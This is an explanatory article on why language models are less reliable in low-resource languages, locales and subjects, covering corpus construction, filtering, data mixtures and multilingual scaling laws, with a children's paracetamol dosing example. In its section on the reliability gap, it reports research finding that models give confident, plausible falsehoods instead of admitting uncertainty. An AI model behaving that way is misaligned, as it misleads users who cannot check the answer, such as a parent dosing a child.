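# Uneven reliability of language models across languages, regions and subject areas

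## What the imbalance is and why it makes reliability depend on the user

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, most of which comes from a few languages, countries and subjects. The same model can therefore be reliable for one person and wrong for another, depending on the language they write in and the country and subject they ask about.

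Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish one-year-old. In Manchester the answer is 5 ml. The NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* gives that dose for children of 6 to 23 months, using infant liquid that contains 120 mg of the drug in every 5 ml. In Ohio the drug is called acetaminophen. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Acetaminophen Dosing Tables for Fever and Pain in Children* describes a liquid with 160 mg in 5 ml and bases the dose on the child's weight. For a child of 18 to 23 pounds, typically one to two years old, KidsHealth's *Giving Your Child Acetaminophen Safely* lists the same 120 mg, or 3.75 ml of the American liquid. A parent in Ohio who followed the British answer would give a third too much, and a parent in Manchester who followed the American one would give a quarter too little.

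A parent in Salem, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, may well ask a chatbot about a paracetamol dose in Tamil, and the safe volume depends on the strength printed on the label. *Prescribing Paracetamol?* (Palanivelraja, Gobinathan and colleagues, 2025) lists six common strengths of syrup in India, from 120 to 500 mg per 5 ml, and three strengths of drops, the strongest with 150 mg per ml. It also reports the case of a one-year-old with acute liver failure. The doctor had prescribed the 120 mg syrup, but the mother had given 5 ml of the strongest drops, about six times as much of the drug, every six hours for two days. The child recovered. A chatbot that answered "5 ml" without asking about the bottle would invite the same mistake, though no chatbot was involved in this case.

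Manchester and Ohio share a language, so their answers differ because of *locale*, the country or region whose facts, institutions and customs a question assumes. Salem also differs in *language*, which matters because far less text exists in Tamil than in English. The question also belongs to a *domain*, the subject area in which someone is using the model. A Tamil bedtime story for the same child would draw on different text, and a weak one would do no harm. One combination of language, locale and domain is a *user context*, and training text can be scarce for any of the three. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) sort rarely recorded knowledge in much the same way, but stress that the categories overlap and add time, since models also do badly on recent events and undigitised history.

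The language of a question is a poor guide to where the user lives. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out that a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Users seldom say which health system they live under, so the language of the question is often the only clue.

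### What a model learns from its text

A model learns from a body of text called its *training corpus*. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) compares training data to a textbook. The comparison is fair, except that a model mostly won't retain something that appears only once in its corpus, while a good student may remember it after one reading.

A program called a *tokeniser* first splits the text into *tokens*, which are often pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable next time. *Post-training* then uses a much smaller set of examples and human ratings to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows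 instructions.

Frequency matters because these adjustments add up. If a fact *f* has probability *p(f)* in the corpus, then, as Badhe and colleagues put it, the expected adjustment that the fact produces is proportional to that probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \mathcal{L}] \propto p(f)$$

A fact that appears ten thousand times in the training data adjusts the model roughly ten thousand times as much as a fact that appears once, and adjustments from other text can undo that single adjustment before it has much effect. Training also favours generic answers. A model can lower its average error on obscure people born in eighteenth-century France by predicting "peasant" instead of learning who each person was. For a children's medicine, the equivalent would be predicting whichever strength the training data mentions most.

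Some kinds of accuracy don't depend on repetition, though. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* contrasts spelling, which follows consistent patterns, with a pet's birthday, which follows none. Errors in patterned material such as spelling disappear as models grow, but an arbitrary fact has to be in the training data, preferably many times. The contrast comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), which also provides a rule of thumb. As the United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* explains it, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model can be expected to get at least 20% of questions about birthdays wrong.

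A model can learn to write a language well from a fairly small corpus, because grammar and spelling recur in every document. It may still not learn specific facts, such as the local dose of a medicine, which may appear in only a handful of documents or in none.

### Speakers and text

The number of people who speak a language says surprisingly little about how much text a model can learn from. In August 2026 the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* plotted the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in it. English alone had nearly half of the addresses, while languages of poorer countries fell short even where they had hundreds of millions of speakers. The World Bank's 2025 report gives figures for the four most widely spoken languages:

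| Language | Share of the world's people who speak it | Share of web addresses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 45% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 15% | 5% (all Chinese) |
| Hindi | 7.6% | no separate figure; part of the 21% for "other languages" |
| Spanish | 6.9% | 4.2% |

German and Russian, at 6% each, both have more addresses than Chinese. The same report estimates that 7.6% of YouTube videos are in Hindi, which matches Hindi speakers' share of the population, but they have produced proportionally less web text.

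The drop is much steeper further down the list. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* is a machine-made compilation, so it is a weak source for speaker numbers, but its page shares come from the official statistics of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In a 2026 crawl, Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, had 0.0127% of the pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, had 0.0046%. Based on these figures and the World Bank's, English has a little over 20 times as many speakers as Gujarati but roughly 3,500 times as many pages.

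The English share of the web is disputed. In *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026), W3Techs reports that 49.7% of websites whose language it could identify use English. Pimienta (2026), in *A Meta Conversation with AI*, defends a figure near 20% from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet. His main objection is that W3Techs ignores the many sites that exist in several languages; a recount that allowed for them gave 22%. He may well be right about the web as a whole, but the dispute matters less for language models, because the World Bank's 45% comes from Common Crawl, and a model can only learn from text that somebody has collected. Pimienta also asked eleven AI applications for the English share, and all of them first answered 50%, though about half mentioned the disagreement. He is a party to the dispute, and some of the applications may have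 searched the web, but their answers still illustrate the effect of frequency, since 50% is the figure that websites usually repeat.

Page counts probably understate the imbalance for specialist questions. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, note that English also has a disproportionate share of the high-quality text used to train leading models, and the World Bank cites an estimate that nearly 98% of scientific papers are in English. A parent who asks about medicine in Tamil is therefore affected by imbalances in both language and subject area.

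Researchers call a language *high-resource* if it has a lot of usable digital text and *low-resource* if it has little, regardless of how many people speak it. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) sets the cut-off at 0.1% of online content but acknowledges that there is no universal one. By Common Crawl's figures, Gujarati and Amharic would both be far below that level. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) finds only one quantitative scheme among the studies it reviews, in which Joshi and colleagues grade languages by how many annotated text collections and Wikipedia articles each has. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists papers that call Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Dutch low-resource, and criticizes the label because it can mean almost any language other than English.

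Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), which gives Swahili and Burmese as examples of low-resource languages, counts poor quality as part of the problem alongside scarcity, because the text that does exist may not represent the language or its speakers' lives. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers the term "low-resourced" because it treats the shortage as something outside factors produce and can change, rather than a property of the language. Quechua, an example in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), has millions of speakers but still lacks the resources for high-performance systems, despite several efforts.

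### The reliability gap

The *reliability gap* between two user contexts is the difference in how often a model is right or behaves as its developer intended. A model that answers 90% of medical questions correctly for English speakers in the United States and 70% for Tamil speakers in India has a gap of 20 percentage points.

An answer has to be right for the user who asked. Bui and colleagues find that most multilingual medical tests translate a question and its answer from another language and count every departure from that answer as an error. This method works for questions about how a drug acts in the body, but it fails for screening guidelines, which differ between countries for legitimate reasons, and it would fail for the paracetamol question too. When they surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, anthropologists favoured answers that adapt to the user's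 culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. They say no existing test separates the questions that should have one answer everywhere from those that should not.

A single average score hides the gap. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for the 95% of users who write in English, and 50% of the time for everyone else. Its average is 88%. If the next version reaches 94% in English and does not improve in other languages, the average rises to 91.8% while the gap widens from 40 points to 44. Real results can follow this pattern. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites a finding that better overall performance does not necessarily reduce differences between languages. Summary measures of inequality can also mislead. *DEPART* (2026) compares models across several multilingual tests, and even the model with the most equal scores by one standard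 index had a gap between its best and worst languages of about a third of its mean score.

Users are poorly placed to notice this imbalance. The parent in Salem sees one answer in one language and has no English answer to compare it with, and most people who could spot the error would not have needed to ask. The wording also gives little sign that an answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so models produce plausible falsehoods when the honest reply would be "I don't know". Badhe and colleagues find that this is common on rare subjects, where models often make fluent but incorrect statements instead of expressing doubt.

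### Competing explanations

The most direct explanation is too little data. If a model learns a fact in proportion to how often it appears in the training data, the model will be less reliable for languages, places and subjects with little text, and the remedy is more text. The scores in *DEPART* are consistent with this, as the average score per language nearly doubles between languages with very little data and those with the most. But that is a correlation, and languages with little text tend to differ from English in other ways too.

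*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disparity to design choices. For example, the standard encoding of text stores an English letter in one byte and a Chinese character in three, so the same number of bytes holds different amounts of content in the two languages. The review finds that gaps between languages often shrink when experimenters equalise how text is split, how it is encoded and how much of each language the model gets. It counts the amount of data as a design choice, which blurs the line between this explanation and the first. The useful distinction is probably between text that does not exist and existing text that developers use sparingly or split badly.

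Another possible explanation is that some languages are inherently harder to model, though the evidence for this has weakened. A 2018 study of 21 languages, discussed by Shani and colleagues, found that models did worse on languages whose words take many forms. The effect largely vanished when the researchers reduced words to their dictionary forms, and in later work that controlled for tokenisation or exposure, this kind of complexity predicted performance much less well. Children also reliably learn whatever language surrounds them. The question remains open because, as Shani and colleagues acknowledge, most of the evidence comes from standard datasets that may under-represent the languages with the least text.

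Stronger models may close some of the gap without special attention to the problem, but the evidence is mixed. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has very few speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50% for Mistral. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that larger models answer everyday questions more accurately, but that several with over 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages. Some much smaller models with highly multilingual training did well in all of them. Earlier studies reviewed in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also found that larger models still recall common facts much better than rare ones.

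The Swiss result also measures agreement between languages rather than accuracy. On a question of local fact, giving the same answer in every language can itself be the error. A model that answered "5 ml" in English, Tamil and Romansh would be 100% consistent, but the dose would still be a third too much for the child in Ohio.

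## How web text becomes a lopsided training corpus

Before a model can learn from a Tamil page about children's medicines, a crawler has to find the page, a classifier has to label it as Tamil, and it has to pass several filters. Every step loses text, and some languages, places and subjects lose far more than others. Developers of the leading models publish little about these steps. One of the fullest public accounts is *FineWeb2* by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), which describes an open corpus in over 1,000 languages. They tested each step by training small models with and without it.

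### Crawling

Most open web corpora start from Common Crawl, whose crawler follows links outwards from a list of seed addresses. Vaughan (2026) reports in *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* that one monthly crawl contained 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts. The crawler will probably miss a page that few other sites link to, however useful the page is.

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English made up 40.6% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl, Turkish 1.3%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%. The World Bank's figure for English, from earlier crawls, was 45%. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) took their own sample of longer pages and found that 43% were in English, followed by Russian (9.8%), German (6.4%), and French and Spanish (5.1% each). These shares probably undercount languages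 in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya, according to *M-GATE* (2026).

The crawl is also uneven by region. In Common Crawl's statistics for 2026, European country domains such as .de and .pl account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9% and African ones for 0.61%. These shares are only a rough guide, since another 45% of pages are on .com or .net, which sites anywhere can use. Common Crawl has been asking speakers of languages other than English for seed addresses since October 2024, and 67 people had made over 4,700 additions according to an early progress report.

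Publishers can also change what a corpus contains by blocking crawlers, usually with a file called robots.txt. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for pages from state-owned and state-funded media in FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb2. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last jump, from about 60%, came after mid-2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to independent outlets blocking crawlers. The size of the rise depends on which outlets count as controlled, and with 2022 labels the share goes from 33% to 82%. State media make up only 0.19% of English pages but matter much more in small languages.

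### Language identification

The next step sorts pages by language. The usual tool is a small classifier that works from short sequences of letters, because larger models are too slow for billions of pages. It outputs the most likely language and a confidence score. In FineWeb, about 40% of all documents were classified as English with a score of at least 0.65. Penedo and colleagues used the other 60% for FineWeb2 and relabelled them with GlotLID, a classifier with 1,880 labels. A page in a language that has no label is either discarded or labelled as the wrong language.

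For each language, they then discarded pages below a threshold *t*, one standard deviation under the median confidence score *X* but always between 0.3 and 0.9:

$$t = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \mathrm{Med}(X) - \sigma(X)\}\}$$

Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8. For Swahili the best threshold was about 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages labeled Swahili.

The classifier's mistakes affect the corpora of small languages most. Suppose a crawl contains 40 million pages in a large language and 4,000 in a small, related one. If the classifier mistakes one in 1,000 of the large language's pages for the small language, it adds 40,000 wrong pages to the 4,000 genuine ones. The small language's corpus is then 91% wrong, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of the large language's pages correctly.

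Penedo and colleagues report that pages wrongly identified as being in a small language sometimes make up more than 90% of that language's data, and that about a third of their 1,900 languages had contamination above 10%. For those languages, they kept only documents that contained at least one word common in the language and rare in others, or that had a web address pointing to the language. The address rule kept some pages in English-based pidgins that the word lists would have excluded.

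Clean test data can make the classifiers look better than they are. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) recruited over eighty annotators to label real web text in 109 language varieties, then ran eight classifiers on it. GlotLID's average F1 score, which penalises both missed text and false matches, was 96.5 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web text. The two sets cover different languages, so the web text may not account for the whole drop. But for most small languages, classifiers have only religious text to learn from, which is poor training for identifying the language of forum posts. *CommonLID* also cites earlier work in which classifiers did worse on social media and non-standard English. Dialect text can therefore drop out of the English corpus before any quality filter runs.

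For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues worked with volunteers to check the output of such pipelines by hand. They read up to 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora in five public datasets, and found that 15 of the corpora did not contain a single correct sentence. In mC4, the dataset for Google's mT5 model, 16% of the lines were in the wrong language when all languages were weighted equally, but only 2.3% when they were weighted by size, so someone who checked a random sample would hardly notice the problem. The figures are rough, because the audit concentrated on the smallest corpora and some volunteers judged languages they did not speak.

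### Removing duplicates

Between 3% and 14% of the tokens in web corpora appear in near-identical form in several documents, according to studies cited by Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*. Penedo and colleagues remove near-duplicates with a method called MinHash. A program cuts each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes a fingerprint of 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any one group. If the documents share a proportion *s* of their combined sequences, the probability of a match is

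$$P = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

The chance that the program flags two documents as duplicates is about 92% if they share 80% of their sequences and 5% if they share half. The program keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates.

Thai and Chinese are written without spaces between words, so the program first needs a tool that finds the word boundaries. Many small languages have no such tool, so Penedo and colleagues used one from the closest related language.

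Penedo and colleagues found that removing duplicates generally improved their models, though by very different amounts in different languages. But it also removes some of the repetition from which models learn facts. A dose that appears on hundreds of differently worded English pages would survive this step, while a Tamil health notice copied word for word by fifty sites would shrink to one page. Penedo and colleagues partly reverse the loss by repeating some documents up to ten times. They give the most weight to documents whose number of copies is associated with a high pass rate in the quality filters. Pages with no copies and pages with very many tend to do badly in those filters.

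### Quality filters

Quality filters are meant to discard spam, menus and gibberish. Most apply simple rules, such as limits on repeated words, average word length or the share of lines that end in punctuation. Limits that suit English work poorly in other languages, since words are shorter in Chinese and longer in German. Penedo and colleagues therefore recalculated the limits for each language. One method set each limit so that it would discard 10% of that language's Wikipedia. In 11 of 14 languages, the finished corpora produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets, including the large open corpora CulturaX and HPLT. Corpora that specialists had tuned for a single language sometimes produced even better models.

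This method still uses Wikipedia as the standard of good text, so a chat thread or a list of clinic opening hours is probably more likely to fail than an encyclopaedia article. Older pipelines used cruder rules. Kreutzer and colleagues write that mC4 drops pages with fewer than three lines of at least 200 characters and pages that contain a word from a list of "bad words". The length rule is stricter for Chinese pages than for English ones because 200 characters hold far more content in Chinese. The word list ignores context, so it can remove advice on sexual health along with pornography.

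Such lists also remove some dialects more than others. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, the English counterpart of mC4, and found that its word list had removed documents in African American and Hispanic-aligned English several times as often as documents in white-aligned English. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) cites this audit as an example of demographic skew that arises after the crawl.

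Some developers instead use a trained classifier that scores each page by how closely it resembles a set of approved texts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on American high-school newspapers. The filter favoured newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Both studies are about English in the United States, so they don't show whether such filters treat Tamil from rural areas the same way.

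Web text covers subjects unevenly even before it is filtered. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that shopping and auction sites are the largest category among the million most visited websites, at 18.6%. A language with plenty of text can still lack whole subjects. One Persian corpus has 72.9 billion tokens, but Mortazavi and colleagues point out that news, blogs and web pages can dominate a corpus of this kind, while clinical notes, contracts and private conversation remain sparse.

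### What remains in small languages

FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because the language classifier learned many of these languages from the Bible, so it is better at finding biblical text than other text.

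In some languages a few news outlets supply much of the rest. Li and colleagues calculated the share of FineWeb2 pages that come from state media:

| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from outlets under government editorial control |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

Russian and Chinese state media also publish a great deal, but their shares are only 1.0% and 0.2% because there is so much other text. *Infini-News* (2026) reports that in Common Crawl's separate news archive, the crawler found only one publisher for some small languages in some months, and none in others.

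Much of what looks like ordinary text in these languages is machine translation. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages into sets that translate one another. A translated sentence belonged to a set of 4.0 languages on average in the ten languages with the most data, and 8.6 in the ten with the least. Quality, scored automatically, fell from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. Machine translation is the most likely explanation, because human translators rarely produce bad translations of the same sentence in eight languages.

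The choice of what to translate also distorts the subject matter. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the English sentences with one translation and 40.1% of those in eight or more languages, while the share of law and government fell from 7.2% to 4.8%. Thompson and colleagues traced a sample of the opinion sentences and found that most came from low-effort English articles, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. Someone had probably translated these articles in bulk to earn advertising money.

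Their crawls end in February 2020, before chatbots became common. Very small languages that no translation system supports would have escaped machine-translated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how many pages in the August 2026 crawl contain text written or edited by AI. Its detectors are harder to calibrate outside English, and it combines the other languages into a single estimate that does not give the rate for any one of them. Corpus builders are therefore least able to detect synthetic text in the languages it could harm most.

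### The final mixture

Developers then decide how much of each source goes into training, and they can repeat or hold back text in whole languages. Few disclose the resulting proportions. Meta reported that the corpus for Llama 2 (2023) was 89.7% English and that about 8% of the tokens for Llama 3 (2024) were non-English.

In May 2026 Takase and Honda published a way to estimate the shares that developers keep to themselves. A model that had learned its corpus perfectly would produce each language about as often as the corpus contains it. They gave each model nothing except the marker that opens a text and let it generate 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens, sampling each token according to the model's own probabilities. A classifier then identified the language of each passage. These are their estimates, in per cent, beside their sample of Common Crawl:

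| | English | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | Japanese | Outside Common Crawl's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7 | 16.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

A check of the method compared its output for Llama 2 with Meta's published language shares, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the proportion of language pairs that the two lists put in the same order, minus the proportion they put in opposite order. The correlation was 0.77 for the smaller Llama 2 model and 0.80 for the larger one, so roughly nine in ten pairs were in the same order. Repeat runs of the larger model gave 0.70 and 0.71, and three models with public corpora gave between 0.61 and 0.71.

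A rank correlation measures only order, so a method could rank every language correctly and still be far off on the share of English. The estimate for Llama 3.1 is somewhat reassuring, because it implies 7.7% non-English text, very close to Meta's figure of 8%.

Other biases are harder to rule out. The estimates come from small versions of each model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger versions may have had a different mixture. The classifier has to label program code as some human language, probably English in most cases, and it misidentifies some text in small languages. Later training also shifts the output, and the correlation fell to about 0.6 for versions of Llama 2 that had been trained further. The method only works if outsiders can run the model as it was before post-training, so it cannot give figures for closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

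Even if the estimates are well off, the gap between the web and the mixture is large. Russian falls from 9.8% of Common Crawl to 0.6% in the estimate for Qwen 3. The web has plenty of Russian, so most of that loss must come from filtering, from added sources that are mainly English or Chinese, or from a decision to use less of it. Takase and Honda suggest a reason for such a decision. Scores on translated tests of general ability rise with total training, whatever the language, so developers who aim at those tests have little reason to add Russian. For Uyghur or Tigrinya, most of the shortage exists before developers choose a mixture.

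### Post-training data

The web supplies few of the example answers and human ratings that post-training needs, and developers rarely publish theirs. A public substitute is LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a website where visitors try out chatbots and vote on their answers. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 of them and found that 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the conversations but 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each, whereas a sample that matched internet users would have had about 31 in Arabic alone. This is only indirect evidence about commercial models, because the website's visitors are not the raters whom companies hire.

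Subject coverage is also skewed. Wu notes that collections of example answers often contain too many popular tasks and too few that require complex reasoning.

Persian shows how far this kind of data can lag behind ordinary text. It is among the twenty most common languages in Common Crawl, and Mortazavi and colleagues reviewed 34 public Persian datasets, several of them large. They still found little data on which answers people prefer, little expert labelling in specialist fields, and little for varieties other than the standard Persian of Iran. Companies may have private datasets that fill these gaps. With only the public data, a developer could teach a model to write fluent Persian but would have few examples of how a Persian-speaking doctor would want it to answer a parent's question.

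## How data share, model size and vocabulary set the quality of each language

If developers trained a model on text in its natural proportions, a small language would hardly figure in the training. They therefore usually sample small languages more heavily. In a common method, the probability of drawing the next passage from language *i* depends on the language's number of tokens *n*, raised to a power γ between 0 and 1:

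$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_j n_j^{\gamma}}$$

At power 1 every language keeps its natural share, and at power 0 all languages get equal shares. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 billion tokens in one language and 1 billion in another, and the developer trains on 500 billion tokens in total:

| Power | Ratio of large to small language | Training tokens in the small language | Times the model reads the small corpus |
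|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.5 billion | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 8 to 1 | 56 billion | 56 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 250 billion | 250 |

At power 0.3, the small language's share rises from 0.1% to 11%, but the developer has no new text in that language. The model therefore trains on the same billion tokens about 56 times, while more than half of the large corpus goes unused.

A method called UniMax evens out languages' shares of the training data but limits how often the model repeats a small corpus. In one UniMax mixture of 420 languages, English gets 5% of the training data and fifty other languages, from German to Tamil, get 1.42% each. The limit on repetition gives languages with less text smaller shares, such as 0.72% for Swahili and 0.011% for Tigrinya. In a trillion tokens of training, the model would still read the Swahili corpus about nine times.

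### A scaling law for many languages

A *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, can estimate how much the ninth or the fifty-sixth reading helps. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *ATLAS*, by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), fitted such a law to 774 training runs. It is the largest public study of multilingual pretraining and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its models had 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The training text covered more than 400 languages, and the study measured the loss in 48 of them.

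The law has the same outline as earlier ones for English:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the runs. What is new is the effective amount of data, which adds up three sources:

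$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t; U_t) + \sum_{i} \tau_i\, S(D_i; U_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}}; U_{\text{other}})$$

The sources are text in the target language, text in the three languages that most often accompany it in training, and all remaining text. Each weight τ is the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the target language. If the weight of Spanish for Catalan were 0.1, ten Spanish tokens would help as much as one Catalan token.

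The function *S* discounts repetition. Until the model has read all *U* unique tokens of a source once, every token counts in full. After that,

$$S(D;U) = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

so each further reading adds less than the one before, and the total can never exceed *U*(1 + 1/λ). With an invented value of 0.1 for λ, a corpus of 1 billion tokens could never count for more than 11 billion. The first four readings would count for 3.6 billion tokens. By the thirtieth the total would be 10.4 billion, and the last 26 of the 56 readings in the example above would add only half a billion between them.

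Longpre and colleagues tested the law on runs they had left out of the fitting. For new mixtures of languages, it explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 70% for an earlier multilingual law and 61% for Chinchilla, the standard law for English. Without the separate term for the three accompanying languages, the figure fell to 66%, so the choice of other languages in the mixture matters. For the largest multilingual models, both older laws did worse than guessing the average loss.

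When the law is fitted separately to English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, the curves are nearly parallel, which means more parameters and more text bring similar gains in all six languages. The curves for Hindi and Swahili turn upwards only when the text begins to repeat. That happens early because the corpus has only 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi and 0.77 billion of Swahili, compared with 2.8 trillion of English.

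### Which languages help each other

Improvement in one language that comes from training on another is called *cross-lingual transfer*. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on a single language and on pairs of languages in equal parts. They noted the loss that a model reached after 42 billion tokens of the target language alone, then counted how many tokens a bilingual model needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

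$$\text{score} = 2 - \frac{d_{\text{pair}}}{d_{\text{alone}}}$$

| Tokens the bilingual model needs | Of these, in the target language | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 63 billion | 31.5 billion | +0.5 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 |
| 105 billion | 52.5 billion | −0.5 |

A score of zero means the partner language makes no difference, and the model still needs 42 billion tokens of target-language text. At +0.5 it needs 10.5 billion fewer of those tokens, and at −0.5 it needs 10.5 billion more.

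The average pair scores below zero. Pairs that share a script average −0.23 and pairs with different scripts average −0.39, which by this definition means about 47 and 50 billion tokens of target text, respectively, instead of 42 billion. Belonging to the same language family also helps, but less than sharing a script. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script matters so much because it lets the two languages use the same tokens.

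English is among the five best training partners for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), a summary for Google's research blog, attributes the success of English, French and Spanish to the amount, quality and variety of their web text. Most of the other good partners are close relatives of the target language. Swedish and German help Norwegian most, Indonesian helps Malay most, and Hebrew helps Arabic most, although Hebrew and Arabic, which belong to the same family, use different scripts.

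How much one language helps another doesn't predict how much it is helped in return. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions is −0.11. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Persian do not, nor do Russian and Vietnamese. A developer who wants to improve Persian therefore can't choose partner languages by looking at which ones Persian improves.

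Longpre and colleagues directly measured only 80 or 90 of the 1,444 transfer scores in the full table (they give both figures). Those scores are all for pairs drawn from ten large languages: English, Russian, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese and Hindi. To estimate the rest, they trained a multilingual model further on one language at a time and recorded how its loss changed in the others. They then used a statistical model to convert these changes into transfer scores.

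The conversion worked well on measured pairs held back for testing, explaining 85% of the variation, but those pairs also came from the ten large languages. The table's finding that Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language and its high rank for Hebrew are therefore extrapolations to languages with far less text. The scores measure how well a model predicts text in general, not whether it can use an individual fact from an English page in a Tamil answer.

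### The curse of multilinguality

All the languages in a model share its parameters, so an adjustment that improves Finnish can make Thai slightly worse. These conflicts become more common as the number of languages grows. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality per language the *curse of multilinguality*. Shani and colleagues report that it is worst for languages with little text and for those most unlike the rest.

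To put a price on it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on up to 50 languages in equal shares and added the number of languages, *K*, to their formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A\,K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

The two powers of *K*, estimated from the runs, are 0.11 and −0.04. The first is positive, so a model needs more parameters as languages are added. The second is negative, so each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model learns some of the same things from text in the other languages. The curse of multilinguality is therefore real but mild, and transfer between languages offsets part of it.

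To cover four times as many languages without reducing quality in any of them, a developer needs the least computation with about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the training data. Each language then has 32% less text than before. For twice as many languages, Longpre and Ebrahimi give 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the data. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so it almost doubles when the number of languages doubles.

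These figures hold only if enough text exists. A developer who went from 50 languages to 200 would need 68% as much text in each of the 150 new languages as each of the original 50 had. Few of the new languages would have that much, since most languages in FineWeb2 have fewer than 10,000 documents. The formula also leaves out the declining value of repeated text, so the smallest languages probably need more computation than it predicts, and at some point no amount would be enough.

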